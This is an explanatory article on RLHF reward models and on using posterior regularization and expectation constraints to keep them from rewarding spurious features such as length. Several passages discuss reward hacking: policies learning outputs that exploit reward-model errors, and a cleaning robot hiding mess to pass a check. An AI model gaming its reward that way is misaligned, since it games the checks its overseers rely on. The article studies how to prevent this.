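# Declarative constraints on learned reward models, and whether they survive policy optimization

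## What is a reward model, and why add constraints to it?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that OpenAI used to train the first ChatGPT and that leading laboratories still use as one of several training stages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human judgements of responses and fit a reward model to them, and finally train the language model to produce responses that score well. In the last step, the language model is called the "policy", meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

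The judgements are usually comparisons, because people can say which of two answers is better far more easily than they can write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give this as the reason for the whole design in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book. A program can often check answers in mathematics and code directly, but such checks capture little of tone, safety or helpfulness, and Liu, Shi and Sun still find learned rewards necessary for those qualities.

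However, comparisons do not reliably teach a reward model everything its designer knows. A designer may be sure that padding an answer with extra words should not raise its score, but even a large set of comparisons may fail to teach the model this. A declarative constraint adds that knowledge directly by stating, as a rule or a number, what must be true of the model's outputs.

### From comparisons to a score

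Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The formula sets the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%.

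Developers build the network from a pretrained language model by adding a small layer that outputs a single number. They adjust the weights to minimize −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over the comparisons. The loss shrinks as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Most reward models, Lambert notes, have no regularization beyond this loss, so nothing else in the training constrains the score where the comparisons don't.

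### From a score to a policy

Training the policy on the raw score alone tends to go badly, since the policy can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

maximize: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β (beta) sets how heavily that movement is penalized. As of 2026, this penalty remains the most popular restraint in RLHF.

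The problem has an exact solution. Divide the objective by −β and it becomes, apart from a term that does not depend on the policy, the KL divergence between π and a distribution proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). A KL divergence is zero when two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, so the best policy is that distribution:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score. Lowering β amplifies differences in score and moves the policy further from the reference policy. If the reference policy produces two responses equally often and one scores a single point higher, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring one about 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1.

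The size of the scores therefore matters as well as their order. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically, and so get the same result on a test of ranking accuracy, but still lead to different policies.

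Actual training only approximates the formula. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model and requires no further training. It draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute its distance from the original policy as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and about 10 for n = 60,000, the largest value they tried. Lowering β or raising n increases the optimization pressure, meaning how strongly the procedure favors high scores.

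### What comparisons leave open

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to one prompt does not change the fit. This is harmless for a single reward model, because the added amount cancels out of the optimal policy. If comparisons covered every possible pair of responses, and judges behaved exactly as the formula assumes, the comparisons would determine everything about the scores except this added amount for each prompt.

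Real comparisons cover a small fraction of the possible responses, and within that fraction good properties are correlated with irrelevant ones. Suppose that in every pair the chosen response is better by one unit of quality and also longer by a hundred words. A reward model that scores quality, one that scores length in hundreds of words, and any weighted average of the two would all give the chosen response a one-point lead. They would all reach the same loss, even with a million more pairs of the same kind. Length here is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the score but isn't what makes a response good. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses the problem formally for several kinds of data, including comparisons, and finds that several reward functions can fit equally well even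 with infinite data.

The closed form shows how much this ambiguity can matter. Suppose the fitted score is nine parts quality and one part length, so that padding an answer with a hundred useless words adds 0.1 to its score. The optimal policy then multiplies the padded answer's probability by 1.1 at β = 1, which hardly anyone would notice, but by about 148 at β = 0.02.

Human preference data may favor longer responses only slightly. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen responses average about 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a gap of under 2%. Reward models nevertheless show a clear association between length and score. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.27 for two eight-billion-parameter reward models on the RewardBench2 benchmark. Such correlations are weak evidence of a fault, since an answer is sometimes longer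 because it is more complete. Some judges may also simply like long answers, in which case the reward model has learned their taste correctly and the designer's objection is to the labels.

Training many reward models on the same comparisons gives better evidence that the data don't determine a single reward model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, and fine-tuned each of them five times. The 25 resulting reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. At the largest size, accuracy on a summarization task was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when choosing the best of 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. They agreed even less on the outputs of a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and least when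 the KL penalty was weak. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found lasting differences between reward models built on different base models, even after controlling for the source and quantity of preference data. So where the comparisons don't settle the score, part of it comes from pretraining.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging several reward models helped but could not remove errors that all the models shared. Their summarizers produced summaries that were too short when tuned for factual accuracy and too wordy when tuned for summary quality, whether they used one reward model or an ensemble. The missing information therefore has to come from something other than another model fit to the same data.

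### Overoptimization

Training maximizes a score called the proxy reward, which stands in for the quality people want, called the true reward. Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy has improved at producing high scores, but those scores no longer reflect what people wanted.

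Measuring how optimizing against a reward model affects true reward would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues treated a reward model with six billion parameters as the truth. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and optimized policies against the proxies. True reward rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, it followed d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are fitted constants, so it peaks at d = a/(2b). With reinforcement learning, true reward followed a similar curve but declined more slowly.

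In one study, the KL penalty acted like stopping training early. The true reward depended on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty. The researchers cautioned that this result could depend on the training settings, and Eisenstein and colleagues found gains from combining the penalty with better reward models. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't identify which high-scoring responses deserve their scores.

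More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a ceiling on the gain in true reward that any policy can draw from M comparisons within a KL budget K:

gain ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here s is the spread of true reward among responses, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Past a certain point, a larger KL budget doesn't help unless the amount of data grows too, and the limit set by the data grows only with the square root of a logarithm. When 2pM goes from a thousand to a million, that limit rises by about 41%. The proof assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the others, which isn't true of real responses, so the experiments matter more than the theorem. With a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted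 shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. The formula doesn't account for facts the designer already knows, such as that padding is irrelevant, which is a fair argument for supplying them some other way.

### Two distributions

Whether a reward model looks sound depends on the responses used to examine it. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish the audit distribution from the policy-induced distribution. The audit distribution is the fixed set of prompts and responses on which developers estimate how much a reward model relies on a feature, or check a constraint. The policy-induced distribution consists of the responses that the optimized policy produces to the prompts it receives.

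The responses a policy writes after optimization can differ greatly from those in the reward model's training data, because optimization is meant to change what the policy writes. Strong optimization moves the policy toward responses that were rare or missing in that data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how superficial correlates of quality come to dominate the score on such responses. Liu and colleagues conclude that good prediction on the training distribution does not guarantee good behaviour on the optimized policy's distribution. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a small example in which the learned reward consists of a true part and a spurious feature, and shows that optimization can lower the rate of truly acceptable answers even though the reward predicted well in training.

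### Constraints as a second source of information

Unlike a comparison, which concerns one pair of responses, a constraint can cover every pair at once. Some constraints apply to individual cases, such as "Two responses that differ only in formatting should receive the same score." Others, called expectation constraints, apply to an average, such as "The longer response wins at most 60% of the time." This constraint still lets the reward model prefer the longer response where the extra length is useful. Methods for training on expectation constraints existed well before reward models for chatbots. One method, posterior regularization, replaces the model's distribution over unobserved labels with the nearest distribution that meets the constraints, then refits the model. Another, generalized expectation criteria, adds a penalty to the loss for the distance between the model's average predictions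 and a stated target.

The idea of using these tools to supervise AI systems goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). One of the paper's five problems was scalable oversight, which is the problem of training a system when people cannot check all of its decisions. In its running example, the owner of an office-cleaning robot might judge the robot's work well after inspecting it for a few hours, but cannot do that for every training run. A quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible, would reward the robot for hiding the mess.

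"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists "distant supervision" as one possible answer. Instead of grading a sample of a system's decisions one by one, people would describe the decisions in the aggregate or give noisy hints about the right evaluations. The paper names generalized expectation criteria as an existing method of this kind. For example, a user could tell a language system that sentences contain at least one noun on average.

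They also warned that extending such methods to agents would mean working with more interactive feedback and with data that may not be independent and identically distributed, i.e. drawn separately from one unchanging source. In the noun example, the sentences in a collection of text stay the same however a program labels them, so an average that holds on a large sample will hold on the rest. But a policy's responses change during training. Developers can make the 60% limit on length hold over every pair in the audit distribution, and then train a policy that writes responses unlike any in those pairs. The limit may no longer hold for those responses, or it may hold while the pressure moves to another spurious feature, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution.

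So a designer who adds a constraint needs to know both whether the trained reward model satisfies it and whether it still has the intended effect after the policy has been optimized.

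## How do posterior regularization and expectation constraints work?

Posterior regularization and related methods come from natural language processing, where several research groups between 2007 and 2010 were looking for ways to train a model with very few labels. A typical task was to split a citation into fields such as author, title and date. Labelling citations by hand is slow, but unlabelled ones are plentiful, and anyone familiar with bibliographies can state facts about them. For example, each field appears at most once, and four digits beginning with 19 or 20 are a date. The new methods used such facts to train on the unlabelled citations.

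For all of these methods, let x be an input, such as a citation, and y its missing label. A model with parameters θ gives each possible label a probability p(y | x), called the model's posterior. A constraint feature φ(x, y) is a number computed from an input and a label, such as the number of title fields in y. An expectation constraint limits the average of φ.

An example shows how the methods differ. Suppose a model assigns two unlabelled film reviews probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 of being positive, and its designer knows that half of the reviews are positive. The expected number of positive reviews under the model is 1.5, but it should be 1.

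### Choosing labels that fit the constraints

Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2007), in *Guiding Semi-Supervision with Constraint-Driven Learning*, took the most direct route and used the constraints to pick labels. Their algorithm first trains a model on the few labelled examples. For each unlabelled input, it then searches for the label y with the highest value of

model score(x, y) − Σₖ ρₖ · dₖ(x, y).

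Here dₖ is roughly the number of changes y would need to satisfy constraint k, and ρₖ is the penalty for each change. The algorithm refits the model to the chosen labels as if they were correct, mixes in a little of the original model to limit drift, and repeats.

If the two reviews are independent, the model gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 to both being positive, 0.36 to only the first being positive, and 0.06 to only the second. The constraint requires exactly one to be positive, so constraint-driven learning labels the first review 1 and the second 0. If violating the constraint instead carries a finite penalty ρ, this labelling scores highest once ρ exceeds log(0.54/0.36), about 0.41.

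Hard labels, however, discard the model's uncertainty. The model gave the second review a slightly higher probability of being positive than negative, but it now trains on that review as a definite negative. Chang and colleagues partly addressed this by keeping the K best labellings of each input, 50 in their experiments, and weighting them equally. But with K = 2 and a large penalty on violations, the labellings (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the two reviews would get equal weight, although (1, 0) is six times as likely under the model.

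### Penalizing the average

Another approach assigns no labels and adds a penalty to the training objective. Mann and McCallum (2010), in *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data*, define a generalized expectation criterion as a term that scores the model's average predictions on unlabelled data. With squared error, training maximizes

L(θ) − w · (E_p[φ] − b)²,

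where L(θ) is the log-likelihood of whatever labelled data there are, E_p[φ] is the average of φ under the model's own predictions, b is the target and w is a weight. Mann and McCallum themselves measured the distance to the target with KL divergence.

The average prediction for the reviews is 0.75 and the target is 0.5, so the penalty is (0.75 − 0.5)² = 0.0625. Gradient descent changes θ to reduce it. If each review had its own parameter, its log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), the slope of the penalty would be 0.25 · p(1 − p), which is 0.0225 for the first review and 0.06 for the second. The less certain prediction would therefore move almost three times as fast at first. After enough small steps to eliminate the penalty, the predictions would be about 0.78 and 0.22.

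Real models share parameters between items, which gives the method much of its power. The gradient for each model feature depends on the covariance between that feature and φ under the model's predictions. A constraint that documents containing "puck" are usually about hockey will therefore also change the weights of other words in those documents.

The penalty alone does not determine a good model, however, because any two probabilities that add up to one, including 0.5 and 0.5, give a penalty of zero. In *Generalized Expectation Criteria*, McCallum, Mann and Druck (2007) acknowledge that in most of their experiments many parameter settings could satisfy the criteria equally well, and that they relied on other terms in the objective to choose among them. Mann and McCallum occasionally ran into the worst case, in which the model meets the target by predicting the same proportions for every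 item. If the targets for three classes are 50%, 35% and 15%, such a model matches them exactly on average, but the classifier puts every item in the first class. They addressed this by sharpening the model's predictions, so that predicting the same proportions for every item no longer met the target so easily.

### Projecting onto the constraint set

Posterior regularization puts a second distribution between the constraints and the model. Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010), in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*, write q(Y) for a distribution over all the missing labels Y of the unlabelled inputs X. The constraints define a set of allowed distributions:

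Q = { q(Y) : E_q[φ(X, Y)] ≤ b }.

"At least" constraints need only a change of sign. To require at least one verb per sentence, for example, φ is minus the number of verbs and b is −1. An equality is two inequalities. Training then maximizes

J(θ) = L(θ) − min over q in Q of KL(q ‖ p(Y | X)).

The second term is the distance from the model's posterior to the nearest allowed distribution, and it is zero if the model already meets the constraints. L(θ) is again a log-likelihood. It covers only the labelled data for a model that just predicts labels, but includes the unlabelled inputs if the model also describes how the inputs arise.

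Computing J requires the nearest q. To find it, attach a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the constraint and a second multiplier, γ, to the requirement that probabilities add up to one. The resulting function is

Σ q log(q/p) + λ(Σ qφ − b) + γ(Σ q − 1),

with each sum running over all possible labellings Y. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each q(Y) is zero, so log q − log p + 1 + λφ + γ = 0. Solving for q gives

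q*(Y) = p(Y | X) · exp(−λφ(X, Y)) / Z(λ),

where Z(λ) is the sum of p · exp(−λφ) over all labellings. The projection keeps the model's distribution and scales each labelling down according to how much φ it contains. The formula has the same form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with −λφ in place of r/β.

The value of λ is still missing. Putting q* back into the function above leaves an expression in λ alone, called the dual problem:

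maximize over λ ≥ 0: −λb − log Z(λ).

The slope of the dual is E_q*[φ] − b, so λ rises while the average of φ under q* exceeds the bound b and stops when the two are equal. If the model already satisfies the constraint, λ stays at zero and q* is p. The dual has one unknown per constraint, far fewer than the original problem, which has one for every possible labelling of the data. When φ is a sum over the same parts the model uses, such as single words or neighbouring pairs, q* has the same structure as the model, so the algorithms that work for p also work for q*.

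For the reviews, φ is the number of positive labels and b is 1. The model's odds of a positive label are 9 to 1 for the first review and 1.5 to 1 for the second, and the projection multiplies both by exp(−λ). Two probabilities add up to one when their odds multiply to one, so 13.5 · exp(−2λ) = 1 and λ is about 1.30. The new odds are 2.45 and 0.41, or probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29. Subtracting 0.25 from both original probabilities would also meet the constraint, but q would be slightly further from the model, with a KL divergence of 0.354 instead of 0.337.

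### The alternating steps

Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold θ fixed and compute q*, the allowed distribution nearest to the model's current posterior.
2. Hold q* fixed and refit θ, treating the probabilities in q* as fractional labels for the unlabelled data and adding any real labels.

Posterior regularization uses the expectation–maximization algorithm, which fits models with hidden variables, and adds the constraints to its first step. Neither step lowers the objective J = L(θ) − KL(q ‖ p), but the algorithm can still get stuck at a local maximum.

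In the second step, the model trains on the first review as 71% positive and on the second as 29% positive. How closely it can match those numbers depends on its parameters. If it can only multiply both of its original log-odds by a single number, the best fit is a factor of about 0.31, which gives probabilities of 67% and 53%. These average 60%, although q* averages exactly 50%. Further rounds shrink the factor towards zero, and both reviews end at 50%, the same useless solution that Mann and McCallum found. A model that could also add a constant to both log-odds would match 71% and 29% exactly on the first round.

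The choice of method does not by itself prevent degenerate solutions. Ganchev and colleagues note that, for a model that only predicts labels, with no labelled data and no preference among parameters, any model whose posterior lies in the constraint set Q is optimal. The constraint has to be combined with real labels or with a model whose structure already favours sensible answers.

### Slack and the choice of the bound

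Designers may state constraints that are only approximately true, or several that cannot all hold at once. If no distribution satisfies them, Q is empty and J is undefined. Slack avoids this by allowing violations. The designer can either cap the total violation at some ε or penalize each unit of violation by σ. Ganchev and colleagues show that the two are equivalent, in the sense that for every cap, some penalty leads to the same parameters.

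In the dual problem, the penalty σ on violations limits the size of the multiplier. With one constraint, λ can't exceed σ. Meeting the constraint on the reviews requires λ = 1.30, so with σ = 1 the projection falls short, giving probabilities of 0.77 and 0.36 and an average of 56%. σ therefore limits how far the constraint can move the probabilities from the model's own predictions.

Chang and colleagues tested whether this flexibility helps. One of their rules for apartment advertisements was that a new field can begin only after a punctuation mark or a line break, which most but not all advertisements obey. With 100 labelled advertisements, a model without constraints labelled 76.3% of words correctly. Accuracy rose to 78.7% with absolute constraints, and to 80.6% when violations carried a finite penalty instead.

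The bound b can come from general knowledge, a small labelled sample or unlabelled data. For example, Ganchev and colleagues trained parsers for Bulgarian and Spanish by requiring that a certain share of the grammatical links in an English sentence carry over to its translation. To set that share, they trained models with different values on one part of the unlabelled text and chose the value, 90%, whose model preserved the most links on the other part.

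An inaccurate target may do little harm, depending on the kind of error. Mann and McCallum tested an inaccurate target on recognizing names in news text, where 84% of the words belonged to one class. Setting the target for that class to 61% reduced accuracy only slightly. But when they estimated the proportions of citation fields from very few labelled citations, the constraint mostly stopped helping. With ten labelled citations, accuracy was 56.1% without the constraint, 57.9% with accurate proportions and 55.5% with estimated ones. The two results are compatible because the first experiment shifted the target smoothly towards equal proportions, whereas a tiny sample can get individual fields badly wrong.

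### Constraints as measurements

Liang, Jordan and Klein (2009), in *Learning From Measurements in Exponential Families*, put labels and constraints on the same footing by treating both as measurements of the hidden labels:

measured value = Σᵢ φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) + noise.

In this framework, a measurement can concern one example, as an ordinary label does, or many, as in "the word 'bedroom' describes the size of the flat at least 90% of the time". Measurements can come from data or from a designer's beliefs. Slack represents the possible error in a measurement. Liang and colleagues used "box noise", under which the true value may lie anywhere within a fixed distance of the stated one. Designers can then estimate how wrong their number might be, which is more natural than deciding how large a penalty weight should be.

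A full Bayesian treatment of measurements requires too much computation, and Ganchev and colleagues show that the other three methods are successive approximations to it. Making the measurement depend only on the average over labellings, rather than on each possible one, gives generalized expectation criteria. Imposing the constraint on a separate distribution q then gives posterior regularization, and restricting q to a single labelling gives constraint-driven learning.

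*Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints* (Bellare, Druck and McCallum, 2009) derives the posterior regularization objective from a different starting point, the principle of maximum entropy. It describes training as two projections. One finds the distribution that meets the constraints and is closest to the model, and the other finds the model that best matches that distribution.

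The main practical reason to prefer this scheme to generalized expectation criteria was speed. When a model labels a sequence of words, computing the covariances for a direct penalty multiplies the computation time by the number of possible labels, or by the square of that number if the constraints are on pairs of neighbouring labels. With the 11 labels used for apartment advertisements, the computation takes 11 or 121 times as long.

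The two methods had similar accuracy. In ten text-classification comparisons, Bellare and colleagues found alternating projections significantly better in three and generalized expectation criteria significantly better in two. On apartment advertisements with no labelled examples, generalized expectation criteria labelled 66.6% of words correctly and alternating projections 61.2%. Adding the constraint that 90% of words have the same label as the word before them raised alternating projections to 68.1%. That constraint would have been impractically slow to use with the direct penalty in generalized expectation criteria.

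### What the original experiments found

The word-alignment experiment by Ganchev and colleagues shows most clearly how a constraint can change a model. The model must match each word of a sentence with its translation in another language, without any examples of correct matches. Standard models tend to match a rare word to four or five unrelated words, because this raises the likelihood of the data. The researchers required each word to have at most one match on average. This is nearly always right, since 98% of the matches that human annotators were sure of are one to one.

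They trained on 100,000 English-French sentence pairs. Precision and recall improved, and the average entropy of the model's translation table, which measures how widely each word's translation probabilities are spread, fell from between 2.0 and 2.6 bits to 0.6. The model has no parameter for one-to-one matching, but training adjusted its existing parameters to favor such matches. This is an encouraging precedent for reward models, which also have no parameter for making length irrelevant.

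Supervising a model through constraints can also take less human time than labelling examples. In *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, Druck, Mann and McCallum (2008) compared having people mark which words indicate which class with having them label whole documents. On a task of separating texts about IBM computers from texts about Macs, one minute of marking words gave 80% accuracy, and ten minutes of labelling documents gave 77%.

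The advantage tends to shrink as labels accumulate. Mann and McCallum supplied the overall class proportions for a protein-structure task with 83,000 unlabelled examples. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 57.1% with two labelled examples and from 56.7% to 58.5% with 100, but made no difference with 1,000. The citation experiments show the same pattern. The table gives the percentage of words labelled correctly by models trained with and without constraints. The constraints were not applied at test time in either case.

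| Labelled citations | Chang and colleagues, labels only | Chang and colleagues, with constraints | Bellare and colleagues, labels only | Bellare and colleagues, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.1 | 71.0 | 62.2 | 74.6 |
| 20 | 70.1 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 85.1 |
| 300 | 86.1 | 88.2 | 94.0 | 94.8 |

Part of each gain comes from the unlabelled citations. With five labels, Chang and colleagues reached 63.6% using unlabelled data without constraints, so the constraints account for a little under half of the rise to 71.0%.

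Bellare and colleagues present their higher scores as an improvement of 3 to 6 points over constraint-driven learning, but they also used a stronger model with richer features. With 20 labels, their model without constraints already did as well as the constrained model of Chang and colleagues. At every size in the table, constraint-driven learning improved on its own baseline by more than their method improved on theirs. A weak baseline leaves more room for improvement, so these larger gains don't show that hard labels are better. But the comparison also can't show how much the soft labels of posterior regularization help.

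Liang and colleagues found smaller gains on apartment advertisements. They specified the most common label for each of 33 words and how often the word had that label. This raised accuracy from 67.7% to 71.4% with ten labelled advertisements, and from 81.5% to 82.5% with 100. They had measured those frequencies on all 100 labelled advertisements, so the result for ten overstates what someone with only ten could achieve.

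In these older tasks, the gains from constraints shrank as extra labels taught the model the same facts. For example, a citation with its fields marked shows where page numbers go. Reward models usually train on many thousands of comparisons, but extra comparisons need not teach them to ignore length. The shrinking gains are therefore weak evidence about what constraints can do for reward models.

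### What the guarantee covers

Without slack, posterior regularization guarantees only that q exactly satisfies the constraint on average over the training data.

An expectation constraint holds on average, so individual cases can violate it. If a sentence must contain at least one verb on average, the distribution q can still give some probability to a labelling with no verb, provided that other labellings have more than one. Constraints over a whole dataset are looser still, since one group of items can exceed the limit if another stays below it. A designer who cares about a particular group has to write a constraint for that group.

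The guarantee also applies only to q, but people normally use the model afterwards. Ganchev and colleagues report that a model with enough capacity typically comes fairly close to satisfying the constraints on new data, but may not satisfy them exactly. On the training data, Pinsker's inequality limits the gap between q and the model. If φ lies between 0 and 1 for each item, and the KL divergence between q and the model averages K per item, the model's average φ can exceed q's by at most √(K/2). Even a K of 0.02 allows a gap of ten percentage points, so the model could reach 70% when q is limited to 60%.

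One way to close the gap is to project again at test time and predict with q. This improved word alignment in every case that Ganchev and colleagues tried. The results of Chang and colleagues also suggest that a model may learn only part of what its constraints express. After training under the constraints with 300 labelled citations, their model labelled 88.2% of words correctly on its own and 93.5% when the search for labels applied the constraints again. The model relied mainly on neighbouring labels, so its parameters could not represent a rule such as "each field appears at most once". Projecting at test time isn't always possible. The Bulgarian and Spanish parsers couldn't do it because their constraint depended on an English translation, which new sentences lacked.

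The constraints are not guaranteed to hold on new data, and relying on them there means assuming that new inputs will resemble the old ones. That was reasonable for these tasks, because people had written the citations, advertisements and parliamentary debates for their own purposes, and nothing searched for inputs that the model would get wrong. If a model mislabelled 2% of citations, its accuracy fell by about 2%. But a policy trained against a reward model with similarly rare errors can learn to produce outputs that trigger those errors almost every time.

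## How can such a constraint be imposed on a reward model?

Posterior regularization needs an unobserved label, a model that gives that label a probability, and a constraint on its average. In preference learning, the unobserved label is which of two responses is better when nobody has compared them. The reward model gives that label a probability through the Bradley–Terry formula, and the constraint specifies how often responses of some kind should win. Unlabelled pairs are easy to generate, because a language model can write two responses to any prompt.

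### Projecting the preference labels

Suppose four unlabelled pairs each contain one short and one long response, and the reward model gives the long one a 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 chance of winning. The average predicted win rate for long responses is therefore 75%, or three of the four comparisons. The designer believes they should win at most 60% on average, or 2.4 of the four.

Let φ be the number of pairs that the long response wins, so that the constraint is E_q[φ] ≤ 2.4. As with the two film reviews, the projection multiplies the odds in each pair by exp(−λ), which subtracts λ from the log-odds:

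log(qᵢ / (1 − qᵢ)) = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) − λ.

At λ = 0, long responses win 75% of the time on average. At λ = 0.5 they win 65%, and at λ = 1 they win 55%. The average falls steadily as λ rises, so a simple search finds the value that gives 60%, which is 0.753.

| Pair | Chance that the long response wins | Log-odds | Log-odds minus 0.753 | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.197 | 1.444 | 0.81 |
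| 2 | 0.80 | 1.386 | 0.633 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.847 | 0.094 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.405 | −0.348 | 0.41 |

In the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds are r(long) − r(short), so subtracting 0.753 from them is the same as subtracting 0.753 from the reward of every long response. A rule about how often long responses win thus becomes a fixed reward penalty. The penalty changes the least certain predictions most. The long response's chance of winning falls by 9 percentage points in the first pair and by 19 in the fourth, where the short response becomes more likely to win.

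This conversion to a single penalty works if "long" describes a response by itself, such as one with more than 300 words, but fails if it means "the longer of the two". For example, three responses to the same prompt might have 100, 200 and 300 words. The projection would lower the longer response's log-odds by 0.753 in every pair. But if a reward function applies a 0.753 penalty between 100 and 200 words, and another between 200 and 300, the penalty between 100 and 300 must be 1.506. No reward function can therefore make all three corrections. Limiting the average length of the winners avoids the problem, because that projection lowers each response's reward in proportion to its length.

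### Refitting the network

The second step trains the reward model on the new probabilities. It minimizes

−Σᵢ [qᵢ log σ(Δᵢ) + (1 − qᵢ) log σ(−Δᵢ)]

together with the ordinary loss on real comparisons, where Δᵢ is the reward of the long response minus the reward of the short one in pair i. The real comparisons stay in the loss to rule out degenerate solutions, such as a 60% chance for every long response. Fractional targets are not new to reward models. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the same kind of loss, with a target of 50–50 whenever a person judged two video clips to be equally good.

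Posterior regularization is generally harder with neural networks. In *Posterior Control of Blackbox Generation*, Li and Rush (2020) applied it to a text generator whose posterior was impractical to compute, so they trained a second network to approximate it and enforced the constraints by gradient descent. A reward model is easier to handle because each label has only two possible values, so the projection can be computed exactly and only the refit needs gradient descent.

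The refit, however, doesn't have to reproduce the uniform penalty. The loss depends only on the difference in reward within each pair, so the network can reach the targets in many ways. It could subtract 0.753 from every long response or add 0.753 to every short one. If the four long responses happen to contain bulleted lists and the short ones don't, it could subtract 0.753 for lists and nothing for length. All of these networks fit the targets perfectly, but one that penalizes only lists would score a long answer in plain prose as highly as before.

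Even ordinary preference training can violate monotonicity, the property that training on the judgement "y is better than z" raises y's score and lowers z's. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six Llama models with one to eight billion parameters. The tests used direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model and derives scores from the policy's probabilities. After a training step, the preferred response's score sometimes fell, and the rejected response's score sometimes rose.

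This can happen even in a very small linear model. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a response's score is a weighted sum of two features. Response a has features (1, 0), b has (2, 0) and c has (0, 1). A judge prefers a to b. Since b has more of the first feature, training lowers that feature's weight. If the weight drops from 1 to 0.5, the score of a falls from 1 to 0.5 and that of b from 2 to 1. This narrows b's lead over a, as it should. But if c has a score of 0.75, the judgement in a's favor has also moved a from above c to below it.

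Bareilles and colleagues prove that if training has reached a well-behaved minimum of the loss, adding a comparison with a very small weight never shifts the margin between the two responses' scores towards the rejected response. A similar guarantee for individual scores would require a condition on a matrix with one row for every possible response, and they think it highly unlikely that any language model meets that condition.

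Some models guarantee more. If each response has its own independent parameter, its score always rises when a judge prefers it, but the model can't predict scores for responses that nobody has compared. Fageot and colleagues found a class of linear models that generalize and are still monotone, provided that their features satisfy a certain condition. Features that sort responses into separate categories satisfy it. A large network learns its own features, which may not meet the condition.

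The same uncertainty applies to a constrained reward model trained on the projected labels. Training pushes the margins within the chosen pairs towards their targets, but it doesn't determine how the responses in those pairs will compare with responses outside them.

### What a designer can declare

Most of the knowledge designers want to add takes one of four forms. In the table, y and y′ are responses to the same prompt x.

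| Structure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion | average of q(long response wins) ≤ b | Long responses win at most 60% of the time. |
| Invariance | r(x, y) = r(x, y′) if y and y′ differ only in an irrelevant feature | "Dolphin and shark" and "Shark and dolphin" get the same score. |
| Monotonicity | r(x, y′) ≥ r(x, y) if y′ has more of a good feature and is otherwise the same | Correcting a wrong date never lowers the score. |
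| Priority | the first goal decides, and the second counts only if the first is nearly tied | Helpfulness matters only between equally safe answers. |

Posterior regularization handles proportions directly, but an average is a poor way to express invariance. Suppose a designer requires paraphrases to beat the original answers half the time on average. A reward model could score the paraphrase two points higher than the original in half of the pairs and two points lower in the other half. The paraphrase would then win 88% of the time in the first half and 12% in the second. These average exactly 50%, so the model would satisfy the constraint even though its scores change with the wording.

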